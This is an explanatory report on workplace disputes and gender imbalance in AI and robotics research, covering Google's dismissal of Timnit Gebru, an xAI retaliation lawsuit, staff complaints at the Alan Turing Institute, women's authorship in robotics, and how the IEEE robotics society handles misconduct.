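More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest within two days of Gebru's departure. David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over her treatment. Bengio left after 14 years, and Apple hired him in May 2021, according to a Reuters report listed on NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell* page. Alex Hanna, a member of the Ethical AI team, said that Google's reorganisation had pushed Bengio out, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*.

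In that reorganisation, Google put its responsible AI teams, including Gebru and Mitchell's, under Marian Croak, a Black engineering executive who had earlier shown interest in the paper. AFP reported that the company named her to the post the day before it dismissed Mitchell. Google said it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more. The Ethical AI team made up a small share of these people, but it was more independent than the other teams, which worked more closely with Google's business. It had persuaded the Gmail team to stop suggesting replies that assumed an engineer was a man, and had introduced "model cards", short public summaries of where an AI system works well and where it fails.

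Dean announced that Google had finished reviewing Gebru's departure, and apologised that the company had not handled it "with more sensitivity". Google would now count progress on diversity in top executives' performance reviews, which partly provided the accountability she had asked for in her email. The company also told researchers it would give them firmer guidance on its goals and priorities. A Google source said projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

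Before this, Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, had complained internally about lawyers' changes to a different paper on language models. He said the lawyers had played down the problems the paper described and removed references to Google's own technology. He compared their intervention to "Big Brother stepping in".

The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, an academic who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. In May 2021, Dean admitted that Google's reputation had suffered among people interested in AI ethics. The same month, Google announced that language models would play a larger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

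The paper probably reached a much larger audience than it would have otherwise. Its authors presented it on 10 March 2021 (UW News, *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks*, 2021). The published version still largely met Google's demand about names. It lists four authors and no Google affiliation, and Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, slides from a talk that September, Bender (2021) named Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as further contributors.

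Gebru decided not to return to a technology company. By June 2021 she was raising money for an independent institute modelled on the Ethical AI team and Black in AI. This became the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group of academics, activists and engineers that she still headed in August 2026 (Democracy Now!, *Deep Unlearning*, 2026). That year she also received a Right Livelihood Award and was about to publish a memoir. Interviewed for *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy", complained that researchers still did not document their work properly, and said that funding for the research had to come from somewhere other than companies or the military.

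### Bias against two women, or a conflict over a product?

Gebru writes in her online profile that Google fired her both for writing about the dangers of language models and for drawing attention to discrimination at work. Many short accounts mention only the paper on language models.

There is good evidence for a conflict over the product. The paper criticised a technology that Google was building into its search engine, its main source of revenue. An employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Carlini's complaint suggests that other critical papers met similar resistance. Some people at Google offered a third explanation, that other responsible AI teams with closer ties to product managers felt Gebru was intruding on their work.

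But a threat to a product doesn't explain why Google handled the matter so abruptly. Researchers there said they could usually work through managers' objections, but Gebru got little chance to do so. The company said managers told her so little partly because they feared she would spread their comments internally. That fear presumably came from her record of speaking out, much of it about the treatment of women and Black employees. Her earlier complaints probably affected how Google dealt with the paper, even if they were not the reason it objected.

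The strongest evidence of retaliation is Google's explanation for ending Gebru's job immediately, since the email it cited was partly a complaint about discrimination. Google could answer that it was punishing a manager for telling staff to abandon their diversity work, which is how Dean described the email. His description is incomplete because Gebru also proposed what they should do instead. Still, an employer might reasonably object to a manager giving such advice, even though it should not punish the complaint in the same email.

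The evidence that Google treated Gebru differently because she is a Black woman is weaker. She and Mitchell said that colleagues left them out of meetings and email threads and denied them credit, which would be exclusion if the reason was their gender or race. But Google had promoted Gebru, and Dean had praised her work only weeks before the dispute. The best test would be to compare her treatment with that of a white man who wrote a similar paper, gave a similar ultimatum and sent a similar email, but no such case is known. Google's dismissal of Mitchell, who is white, fits retaliation for complaining better than racial bias alone.

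The conflict over the product therefore better explains why Google ordered the paper withdrawn, while the history of complaints better explains why it removed Gebru so quickly. The two explanations are hard to separate because Gebru and Mitchell studied discrimination in Google's technology and also objected to discrimination in its workplace, often to the same managers. The WIRED opinion article *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020) made a broader version of this point, connecting the mainly white and male AI workforce with large companies' control over AI research.

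### A 2026 lawsuit against xAI

In a more recent case, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. Kim had joined in 2024 and led the team that built research tools for developing the chatbot Grok. He alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 in retaliation for repeatedly warning that Grok could encourage discrimination and help people make weapons of mass destruction, but he does not allege personal bias.

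*xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) reports that, in the lawsuit, Kim blames his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, and not Musk. Kim says Musk had told the company to carry out proper safety tests. He alleges that Ba once told him "AI will kill us all anyway", and dismissed him without a satisfactory reason in the week Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders.

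Like Gebru, Kim says he lost his job after criticising a technology his employer was selling. But he complained about discrimination in Grok's output, and press accounts of the suit do not mention any complaint about how xAI treated its staff. His claims are allegations, and Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the lawsuit.

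Kim, by then president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, repeated his account at a New York City Council hearing in October. When council members asked about his dismissal, a senior government relations manager at SpaceX said she did not know about it, according to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed the manager was lying.

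## Staff complaints at the Alan Turing Institute

Complaints about the workplace also became mixed up with a dispute over research at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. In early 2024 staff objected that it had just given four senior posts to men. By August 2025 a group of them had told a regulator that the institute had a "toxic internal culture" and might collapse, while the government was pressing it to concentrate on defence. Much of the coverage runs together the gender balance of the leadership, people's fear of speaking up, and the choice of what to research. The main documents had different subjects:

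| Date | Document | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Open letter with more than 180 signatures | Lack of women in senior posts |
| Late 2024 | Letter to the board from 93 staff | Confidence in the leadership, governance, diversity, strategy, redundancies |
| July 2025 | Letter from the technology secretary to the chair | Defence work, new leaders, future funding |
| August 2025 | Staff complaint to the Charity Commission | The board's oversight, spending, delivery, internal culture |

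### How the institute is funded and run

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) founded the institute in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder. Eight more universities joined in 2018, according to BusinessCloud, a business news site. The institute is legally a charity, so a board of trustees is responsible for it and the Charity Commission regulates it.

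Most of the institute's £45 million income in the year to March 2024 came from the government, and EPSRC had awarded it £100 million in core funding over the next five years, as reported in Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). That is £20 million a year, a little under half of its income at the time. Despite this funding, ministers do not choose the institute's chair or chief executive and play no part in setting its strategy, according to UnHerd, an opinion magazine.

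Concerns about how the institute was run predate the staff complaints. A panel of outside experts reviewed the institute in September 2023, and the review was later published as EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). The panel found clear value in the institute's work but called its governance structure a "hindrance", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

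### Four men in senior posts

In January 2024 the institute appointed four men as science and innovation directors. The following month, more than 180 people signed an open letter that criticised the lack of women in its senior leadership and questioned whether it took inclusion seriously. BusinessCloud describes all the signatories as staff. The institute attributes the letter to "the Turing community", which can also include students and fellows, so it is unclear how many employees signed.

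The most detailed figures are in the Alan Turing Institute's *Equality, diversity and inclusion annual report 2023*, which covers October 2023 to September 2024. Women made up 37 percent of the institute's researchers, compared with 49 percent in British higher education as a whole. In professional services, which includes support staff such as lawyers and recruiters, they made up 69 percent, compared with 63 percent nationally. The national figures include every academic subject, so they are a demanding comparison for an AI institute. Women hold only about 22 percent of AI jobs, according to the estimate used in the affinity groups' survey, which is considerably lower than their share of the institute's researchers.

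But the letter was about senior posts, which the published figures barely cover. Women held 40 percent of research jobs in pay bands 3 and 4. The institute gives no breakdown for bands 5 to 8, which presumably include the directors, because it withholds percentages for groups of fewer than about 23 people to protect privacy. Women received 51 percent of promotions, but that figure includes support staff and moves from research assistant to research associate, so it does not show that women had an equal chance of reaching senior posts.

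The Alan Turing Institute's *Gender pay gap report* (2023) said that a much higher proportion of men than women in research roles had permanent contracts, and linked this to the institute's lack of senior women. Support staff had no such gap. If the gap among researchers lasted until the 2025 restructuring, women researchers were more exposed to the restructuring than men, because managers planned to let some fixed-term contracts expire.

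The four appointments are weak evidence of bias in selection. If women made up 37 percent of equally good candidates, four random choices would all be men about 16 percent of the time, and if they made up 22 percent, about 37 percent of the time. A fair choice among the people who apply can still produce a leadership with very few women, which seems closer to what the signatories objected to. The chief executive at the time, Jean Innes, was a woman, so their complaint concerned the level below her.

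The institute cited the letter as a reason for its Diverse Leaders project. Project staff tried a new way of attracting candidates for director posts, reviewed recruitment data and held focus groups. In its report, the institute acknowledged "challenges", including changes to its senior structure, the shortage of people from some groups in the field and gaps in its own data. It said it was carrying out the project's recommendations but did not list them.

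The report's figures on disability and promotion attracted less attention. More than 95 percent of those promoted had no known disability, although 33 percent of support staff and 55 percent of researchers reported one that year. The institute had changed how it asked about disability, and incomplete records may explain part of the gap. The institute did not explain the gap, but it should have, because many disabled respondents to the affinity groups' survey worried that asking for adjustments would harm their careers.

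### The no-confidence letter and the turn to defence

At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter to say they lacked confidence in the leadership team, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The institute had between 400 and 500 employees, so about a fifth of the workforce signed. BusinessCloud reported that their concerns still included diversity, but also governance, transparency, strategy and a coming round of redundancies. Some later accounts confuse this letter with the earlier one. Faragher (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations*, wrote that around 180 staff had declared no confidence in the leadership after the appointment of the four men. That combines the number of signatures on the first letter with the main message of the second.

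By then the institute was restructuring under a plan called Turing 2.0, which replaced many separate research projects with a few large programmes. In April 2025 its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would continue with 22 of its 104 projects. By the autumn it had closed, completed or handed over 78, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

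In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK. Kyle wanted defence and national security at the core of the institute's work, and suggested changing its leadership to match. He wrote that the institute should keep receiving the money it needed for its reforms, but that its longer-term funding could be reviewed the next year. Staff and some journalists called this a threat to withdraw funding. Kyle's wording was milder, but an organisation that gets most of its income from the state could reasonably read it that way.

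The institute told about 50 people they were at risk of redundancy. The projects due to close included work on detecting online harms, inequality in the housing market, the effects of major policies on health inequality, and social bias in AI outputs, as reported in The Guardian's *Staff at UK’s top AI institute complain to watchdog* (2025). It also planned to pause studies of AI's effects on human rights and democracy. Managers made these decisions under pressure from a funder, so the decisions don't indicate whether a team's make-up affects what it studies.

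People outside the institute disagreed about the change. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). UnHerd argued that the institute had been slow to recognise the importance of large language models and had lost its way in political debates about ethics, and that people working in AI had more respect for its defence team. In Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025), Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, warned that a narrow focus could exclude many academics from the institute's work. These arguments are about what a national institute is for, and someone could agree with Kyle about defence and still think that the institute treated its staff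 badly.

### The complaint to the Charity Commission

In August 2025 a group of current staff complained to the Charity Commission. They raised eight points of concern and warned that the institute was in danger of collapse. The accusations that journalists reported include these:

- The trustees had failed to give strategic direction or hold leaders accountable.
- The leadership had misused public funds, and nobody had answered for how the money was spent.
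- The institute was failing to deliver on its mission.
- The board had not properly overseen a series of senior departures and appointments under Innes.
- Staff worked in a culture of "fear, exclusion, and defensiveness".
- The board had not acted on the no-confidence letter.

Most of the complaint concerns governance and money. The Guardian reported no allegation of sexual harassment and did not explain who was excluded or from what. The complaint is therefore closer to a description of a hostile climate and can't be counted as evidence of discrimination against women, even though the first letter was about the lack of women in senior posts.

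The people behind the complaint spoke to the BBC anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. They accused the institute of "retaliation" and defensiveness (BBC, *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*). Their fear was probably real, but it is hard to separate from the redundancies, since any employee might keep quiet while managers decided which jobs to cut. The press accounts do not describe a specific act of retaliation that outsiders could check. Many people were also willing to criticise the leadership in the two letters of 2024, though doing so as a group is safer than doing so alone.

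### The institute's replies

Gurr and Innes wrote to staff that recent months had been "challenging". They said they had not seen the complaint and were committed to honesty, openness and accountability, and they linked to the whistleblowing guidelines. They did not respond directly to the accusations about the institute's culture. The complainants dismissed the letter as "just talk".

The institute also said that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC, had received an earlier whistleblowing complaint in 2024, and that an independent investigation had found no concerns. UKRI told Civil Society that it had not investigated this complaint itself, because the institute is a separate legal entity, and had instead passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team.

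Gurr went further in October, telling the BBC that a third party had independently investigated every concern and that "we've not found any substance" (*Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*). He said he sympathised with staff who had found the changes hard, but he did not apologise or name the investigator.

These statements are compatible if the whistleblowing team hired an outside investigator. An organisation can commission an honest investigation of itself, and a finding of no concerns is better evidence than a denial. But without the investigator's name, instructions or report, people outside the institute cannot judge how far the inquiry went or whether staff felt safe talking to the investigator. The University of Rochester's trustees also chose and paid for their own investigator, but the public could read her report. Gurr also made his statement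 while the Charity Commission was still examining the staff's complaint.

Some critics of the institute doubted the complainants' motives. UnHerd attributed the complaint to staff who were "aggrieved that their projects have been cut", and argued that giving in to them would take the institute further from what the government wanted. That motive is plausible for some of them, since the complaint came shortly after the redundancy notices, but they could still be right about how managers carried out the restructuring. The no-confidence letter also came months before Kyle's intervention, and the letter about the four directors was earlier still. The complainants agreed with their critics on some points. Like Kyle, they wanted new leaders, and like the 2023 panel, they found fault with the institute's governance.

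### Resignation, and the regulator's decision

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025. She said the restructuring was coming to an end and that it was "the right time for new leadership". By then, the Charity Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Innes had faced pressure from the government and her staff, but she did not say in her statement whether either had influenced her decision.

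One employee said her departure alone would not solve the problem, because some board members and executives had been in post for years before she arrived. Three senior directors and the chief technology officer also left. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) that he worried defence work could serve as "cover for broader institutional failure", though he did not object to the work itself.

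In March 2026 the Charity Commission closed its case and gave the trustees formal regulatory advice on their legal duties in areas such as financial oversight and managing organisational change, as reported in The Guardian's *Charity Commission Warns Alan Turing Institute of Its Legal Duties After Complaints* (2026). It did not open a statutory inquiry, its formal type of investigation, but said it could contact the institute again if there was evidence that trustees were ignoring the advice.

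The Guardian reports no finding by the Commission on whether the institute had a toxic culture. The Commission's advice about managing change may touch on how managers treated staff, but it does not establish whether people were afraid to speak up or suffered for doing so. It also does not confirm Gurr's claim that the concerns had no substance, because the Commission would have had little reason to advise the trustees on their duties if it had been satisfied with everything they had done. Jennifer Sigafoos, a charity law specialist at the University of Liverpool, thought the Commission was not "fully satisfied" with the trustees and expected both sides to feel vindicated. A source close to the complainants said the response "more than vindicated" them, while the institute said it was pleased that the case had closed.

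Outsiders may never learn much more, because the Charity Commission publishes concluding statements only exceptionally for cases that fall short of a statutory inquiry (*Case concluding statements*). In the year to March 2026, it received 594 whistleblowing disclosures, opened 465 compliance cases and gave regulatory advice to the trustees of 23 charities, according to Civil Society's *Charity whistleblowing disclosures rise to record levels* (2026). Opening a case was therefore routine, but formal advice looks much rarer. Civil Society does not make clear whether the 23 include charities that received advice at the end of a compliance case, so formal advice may have been more common.

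### New leadership and two reviews

Innes's replacement was George Williamson, chief executive of His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which works on national security. His appointment matched Kyle's request for leaders with a defence or security background.

In April 2026 UKRI published the conclusions of a midterm review. The panel found scientific excellence at the institute but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. It recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, more transparent governance, and the return of outside scientific advice. UKRI's list of main recommendations does not include staff culture, whistleblowing or the number of women in senior posts. UKRI asked for a plan by September and said it would then have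 the plan independently assessed.

On 30 November 2026 an academic review found that the institute was making "positive progress" towards better value for taxpayers' money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). That is good news for the institute's funding, but better value for money is not evidence that its staff now feel safe to complain.

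## Women's experience and numbers in robotics

Women made up only 11 to 12 percent of authors in the most comprehensive count of robotics papers so far, compared with 37 percent of researchers at the Alan Turing Institute. In *Underrepresentation of Women in Robotics Research*, Fields, Ho and colleagues (2024) looked at 12,878 people who were first or last authors on 11,629 papers from 2019 to 2021. The papers came from one journal, the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), and all the conferences that the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society fully sponsors. The society is the robotics branch of IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, and its flagship conference is the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA).

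### How the count worked

The female author ratio, meaning the share of counted authors identified as women, ranged from 6 to 24 percent across venues. Both extremes came from fairly small conferences, and the smallest had only 41 papers, so some of the spread is probably chance. The researchers found no trend over the three years, although three years is a short time in which to see one. They compared their result with earlier counts in other parts of computing:

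| Field | Women among counted authors |
| --- | --- |
| Computer science education | 42% |
| Human–computer interaction | 26% |
| Computer science overall | 16–26% |
| Software engineering and languages | 14% |
| Artificial intelligence | 12% |
| Robotics | 11–12% |
| Computer systems | 10% |
| Theory and algorithms | 8% |

The earlier counts cover different years and use different methods, so small differences between rows mean little. Women's share of robotics is roughly the same as their share of AI, and both are far below their share of the parts of computing that study teaching or users.

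Fields and colleagues took the gender of 43 percent of the authors from biographies on IEEE's publication site. They looked up most of the others on LinkedIn, Google Scholar, and university or company pages. For the last 10 percent or so, they used Genderize.io, a service that estimates gender from a first name, and accepted its result only when its confidence was at least 70 percent. That left 340 people, or 2.6 percent, unclassified.

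The researchers acknowledge that the method can misjudge people's gender from a name or profile and takes no proper account of nonbinary people. These errors are unlikely to change the overall picture. If all 340 unclassified people were women, women's share would rise to about 14 percent. If one in ten of the roughly 1,290 guesses from first names was wrong, the share would change by less than one percentage point. The true share would then be slightly lower than the measured one, because there are so many more men that most of the errors would be men counted as women.

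### Why first and last authors did not differ

In robotics, the first author is usually the student or junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last author is usually the head of the lab. Fields and colleagues found no significant difference between the share of women among first authors and the share among last authors. They had expected more women among first authors, because the share of women in academia generally falls between those two career stages.

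The count doesn't establish that robotics keeps its women after the doctorate. Today's lab heads were students ten or more years ago, and the count doesn't include the share of women among their fellow students. If women were 15 percent of those students, they were only about three quarters as likely as men to become last authors. If they were 8 percent, they were about one and a half times as likely. Researchers could learn which is closer to the truth only by following the same people over time.

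The count also misses anyone who left before publishing as a first author. It counts people once for every paper, so a few prolific lab heads are counted many times. Daniela Rus was last author of 63 papers, about one in twenty of those with a woman as last author. Fields and colleagues concluded that such outliers had no significant effect, since about 95 percent of last authors had three papers or fewer, and the most prolific person they named, Masayuki Inaba, is a man.

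Still, the equal shares mean that most of the gap already exists when people publish their first papers. Poor treatment in research groups may well drive women out later, but it can't be the main reason that only about one first author in nine is a woman, unless it puts students off before they start.

In 2022, Fields and colleagues also surveyed 133 people in robotics about when they first encountered the subject. Depending on gender, 16 to 21 percent first encountered it before university and 65 to 74 percent as undergraduates. Fields and colleagues suggest that more undergraduate courses, clubs and research placements could help close the gender gap. This is plausible, but the survey supports it only weakly, because it included only people who had ended up in robotics, and men and women gave similar answers.

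### Newer figures

No newer count of robotics authors seems to have appeared. The closest count comes from AI. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers a Brazilian conference on intelligent systems and used a language model to infer first authors' gender from their given names. Women were 13.9 percent of the first authors it could classify from 2015 to 2025. The yearly figure rose from 8.2 percent in 2022 to 21.8 percent in 2023, then was back to 10.6 percent in 2025, when it was based on 15 women. A single good year is weak evidence of progress when the numbers are this small.

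Women made up a somewhat larger share, 18 percent, of those attending the robotics society's conferences, according to Admoni and Ramirez-Amaro (2023), in *IDEA*. Attendees include company staff and people named in the middle of an author list, so this figure and the 12 percent count could both be right. But the same article reports that only 8 percent of attendees were graduate students, which seems too low for conferences where students present much of the work and makes the 18 percent harder to trust.

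Women are more visible in running the conferences. Robohub's *Women in engineering at IROS 2014* (2014) reported that ICRA 2015 had an organising committee of about 50 people, all of them women. Fields and colleagues cite research that found conference leadership becoming more diverse. The flat authorship figures for 2019 to 2021 suggest that this had not yet changed who wrote the papers.

### The only woman in the lab

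An average also doesn't show how women are distributed. Andra Keay, of the network Women in Robotics, told The Robot Report that people hear a percentage and assume it is the same everywhere. Even if it were, many women would work without female colleagues. If groups were assembled at random from a population that is 11.5 percent women, a woman in a group of ten would be the only woman about a third of the time, and in a group of five about 61 percent of the time.

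The most detailed account of women's experience in robotics comes from Switzerland. In February and March 2021, the equal opportunities committee of NCCR Robotics, a national network of robotics labs, invited all 21 of its women researchers to an interview. Fourteen accepted, two refused and five did not reply. Three committee members, a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student, did the interviews, avoiding anyone from their own lab. Participants could check the notes afterwards.

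NCCR Robotics (2021) reports that the women it asked were mostly positive about their working conditions and visibility: five answered "very positive", seven "positive" and two "neutral". Nine said they did not feel treated differently, and five said they did.

The complaints were more specific than those answers suggest. One woman was frustrated at always being "the woman in the lab" and wanted her gender to stop being a topic. Another, the first woman of colour in her lab's history, said colleagues left her out of conversations, though she thought this was partly because they spoke a language she was still learning. A third described male colleagues who explained away the problems women face and used "feminism" as an insult. But one of those who felt treated differently meant only that people asked her how she was doing more often than they would ask a man.

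Several women said they had extra work because there were so few of them. Committees and event organizers wanted a woman, so they kept inviting the same few people. One woman said that being offered opportunities because of her gender made her doubt whether she deserved them. This also helps explain why most of the women opposed a special fund for women who wanted to start companies. They preferred training, mentoring and better information about the funds open to everyone.

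Supervisors made a large difference to women's experience. Women who were happy with their hours credited lab heads who told people to take holidays and didn't expect them to work at weekends. One interviewee said a professor with no experience of employing women had to accept that the lab would change when he hired them. Another thought supervisors rewarded men for presenting their results with unwarranted confidence, while women tended to play theirs down. A woman who ran a lab noticed that it attracted other women.

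Participants gave impressions rather than numbers when they discussed people leaving. One knew many people who "gave up because did not want to fight anymore", some of them already postdoctoral researchers. Another asked whether robotics loses women faster than men, and whether both might be moving to data science. A third knew at least four students who had abandoned their doctorates during the pandemic, which she attributed to the strain on their mental health and the lack of a community. Access to day care was also a problem, and at least one man had left because he could not find any.

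The interviews reached two thirds of the women in the network, a good response, but could not include anyone who had already left. The interviewers belonged to the committee whose work they were asking about, which may have made some answers less critical. They did not ask about sexual harassment, so the interviews don't measure how common it was.

### Hands-on work, long hours and competitions

Unlike most AI research, robotics involves building and repairing machines. One of the Swiss interviewees described a stereotype of the "male engineer" who does all the hands-on work, and said people were surprised to hear a woman discuss welding. Another thought that hype about some types of robotics hides how varied the field is and puts off people who might have felt at home in its neglected areas. Some women in educational robotics felt marginal because the network seemed to value their subject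 less than its other projects.

Many interviewees worked very long hours, but they attributed this to academic research in general rather than to working with robots. One said that meetings after five o'clock clashed with her family schedule. The committee proposed that lab heads stop holding meetings that late and allow flexible hours and some work from home. Working from home is probably harder for people who need a shared robot, but the interviews did not cover this.

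Much less is known about robotics competitions and field trials. Competitions are a regular part of the field, with 11 at ICRA 2024 alone, according to IEEE RAS's *RAS AdCom WebEx Meeting* (2024), the minutes of the robotics society's governing committee. No study seems to have examined how women fare in the student teams that enter them, or in field trials. Interviews with field scientists in other subjects linked harassment to sites where rules were missing or unenforced. Robotics teams that test machines far from campus may face similar conditions, which is a reason to study them.

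### Two surveys, and no rate for robotics

No study so far gives a rate of sexual harassment in robotics. Public cases also provide little evidence about the field. For example, Andy Rubin once led Google's robotics division, but the woman who accused him worked on Android.

A recent survey covers women in robotics in the Middle East, a region that earlier research had mostly overlooked. IROS met there for the first time in October 2024, in Abu Dhabi, and hosted a forum and a lunch panel for women in engineering. According to *Women in Robotics* (Ashour, Aldhaheri and colleagues, 2025), these events drew attention to the small but growing number of women roboticists in the region and prompted the survey. It complements the Swiss interviews, since women in the two regions may face quite different obstacles, but it was designed to explore experiences, not to measure harassment across the field.

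The largest relevant survey covers engineering in general. In 2017 IEEE questioned its women members around the world, and more than 4,500 answered. Almost half worked in academia and about 30 percent in private industry, and 65 percent lived outside the United States. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Survey Finds That Female Technologists Face Unequal Treatment and Sexist Workplaces* gives the main results:

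- More than 70 percent said that people had directed questions to male colleagues that they should have been asked themselves, and a similar share said male co-workers had made disparaging comments about them.
- More than half had seen sexist behaviour at conferences and other meetings away from work.
- Twenty-eight percent had received an unwanted sexual advance at work from a male colleague or superior.
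- About half of the women took some kind of action over it, and 47 percent of those who reported it were dissatisfied with their employer's response.

The 28 percent covers only sexual advances, so it cannot be compared with the 58 percent of women in academia who reported any kind of sexual harassment. Many of the disparaging comments would probably count as gender harassment, which would make the total much higher. However, women with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. IEEE Spectrum gives no separate results for roboticists, who are a small part of IEEE's membership, so none of these percentages can be used as a rate for robotics.

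Women in the survey who took no action over an advance feared for their careers, thought acting would make no difference, or wanted to forget about it. IEEE's board then set up a committee on diversity and professional ethics, partly in response to suggestions from the survey. On the committee's advice, IEEE created a single place for reporting misconduct and changed its rules on mediation, judgments, appeals and sanctions from April 2021, according to The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021).

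### How the robotics society handles misconduct

The IEEE RAS code of conduct applies to everyone at the society's events, online or in person. It bans abuse, discriminatory harassment and sexual harassment, and warns that a joke or a compliment can still be harassment. It defines sexual harassment as unwelcome advances and other conduct of a sexual nature, a narrower definition than the National Academies use. Telling a student that women can't build robots would instead be discriminatory harassment, because it denigrates her for her gender, but the same sanctions apply to both kinds of harassment.

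As sanctions, the society may remove someone from an event without a refund, ban them from future events and from publishing with IEEE, exclude them from leadership posts, or end their membership. For a researcher who depends on ICRA and IROS papers, a publishing ban could be worse than losing a job.

The society admits that reporting to a conference chair or an IEEE administrator "can be intimidating". It therefore created the Committee to Aid Reporting on Misconduct Concerns (CARES), whose members listen in confidence and advise people on their options. IEEE RAS's *RAS CARES Operations* requires the committee to have at least six members from three world regions, all with yearly training in preventing harassment and in listening. At least two must be available at each of the society's three main conferences, in person or by video, and members also hold monthly office hours.

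CARES cannot investigate a complaint, punish anyone, or pass a complaint on. The person who experienced the misconduct must report it to IEEE, which handles the case under its own policy, and CARES may not take part. The code gives the society the right to impose sanctions, but IEEE judges formal complaints, so the people a student is most likely to know and trust have no say in the result.

This separation lets a student talk through an incident without setting off an investigation, and the members who comfort her do not later have to judge the accused. But it leaves her to take the hardest step, reporting the incident, alone. Zhu, an academic who has worked at a space flight laboratory in Hawaii, describes another kind of help, from outside robotics, in *Sexual Harassment from a Lady Academic's Perspective*. She writes that someone repeatedly touched her at a conference after she had objected,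 and that a friend helped her report it anonymously by removing identifying data from the document and forwarding it to the organisers. A CARES member could advise a student to report this way but could not forward the report for her.

Choosing members involves a similar trade-off. The committee wants well-known, respected people, since students may find them easier to trust. IEEE RAS's *CARES Members* lists Nancy Amato and Frank Park among the co-chairs, and both were also voting officers of the society in May 2024. But in a small field, such people are likely to know whoever a student wants to complain about. The rules partly address this by requiring a member with a conflict of interest, such as a shared employer or joint research, to refer the student to someone else. At ICRA 2025, the affinity group Queer in Robotics (2025) told its participants that they could contact either CARES or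 the safety team of Queer in AI.

IEEE also accepts reports only about its own activities and will not review complaints about its members' employers. If a supervisor harasses a student in a university lab, she has to complain to the university, even if he also chairs a session at ICRA.

CARES must give the society's governing committee a yearly anonymous summary, including the number and nature of complaints and how they ended. No such figures seem to be public. Neither the May 2024 minutes nor the May 2025 minutes (IEEE RAS, *RAS AdCom Meeting*, 2025) contain any. According to the 2025 minutes, 6,321 people checked in at ICRA that month, so even a low rate of misconduct could produce many incidents.

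Other societies publish their figures without identifying anyone. The American Association of Biological Anthropologists (AABA) received nine complaints in 2023–24, eight of them about its 2023 annual meeting, according to AABA's *HCARE Annual Report* (2024). It received six the following year. Members can't tell from such numbers how common harassment is, but they can see that someone uses the system and that cases reach an end. AABA's *HCARE Annual Report* (2025) says that the association's president and programme coordinators asked the committee several times whether people nominated for posts, or proposed as session chairs, had complaints against them. CARES members could hardly answer that question, because they may not discuss an incident outside the committee unless the person who reported it tells them to.

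CARES still operates, and ICRA 2027's *RAS CARES* directs participants to it. In May 2025, when many American employers were cutting their DEI programmes, the society's governing committee voted to reaffirm its commitment to diversity and instructed its president to petition IEEE to do the same. The society's spending on diversity has been modest. Admoni and Ramirez-Amaro report that a travel programme for newcomers from underrepresented groups and countries received 101 applications in its first round, in 2023, and supported four people. The society took in about $17 million that year. For 2026, it planned a change with a much wider reach, hiding authors' and reviewers' names from each other at every conference it fully sponsors.

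## Experiments on bias in hiring and peer review

Hiding authors' names, as the robotics society planned to do from 2026, makes review fairer only if reviewers judge the same work differently when they know who wrote it. Acceptance rates alone can't show whether they do, because two groups of authors may submit different kinds of papers. Researchers therefore try to keep the work the same and change only what evaluators know about the person who did it.

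In hiring experiments, researchers give evaluators identical applications under randomly assigned names, so any difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from the name. To study bias in peer review, they compare double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, with single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures evaluators' mental associations, which may or may not affect their decisions.

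### The Implicit Association Test

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test in 1998. A person sorts words as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. In some rounds of the gender and science version, words for men and science share one key, and words for women and the arts share the other. In other rounds, women and science share a key. Someone who sorts faster when men and science share a key gets a score that indicates an association between the two. The score is the difference between the average response times in the two kinds of round, divided by a measure of how much that person's times vary.

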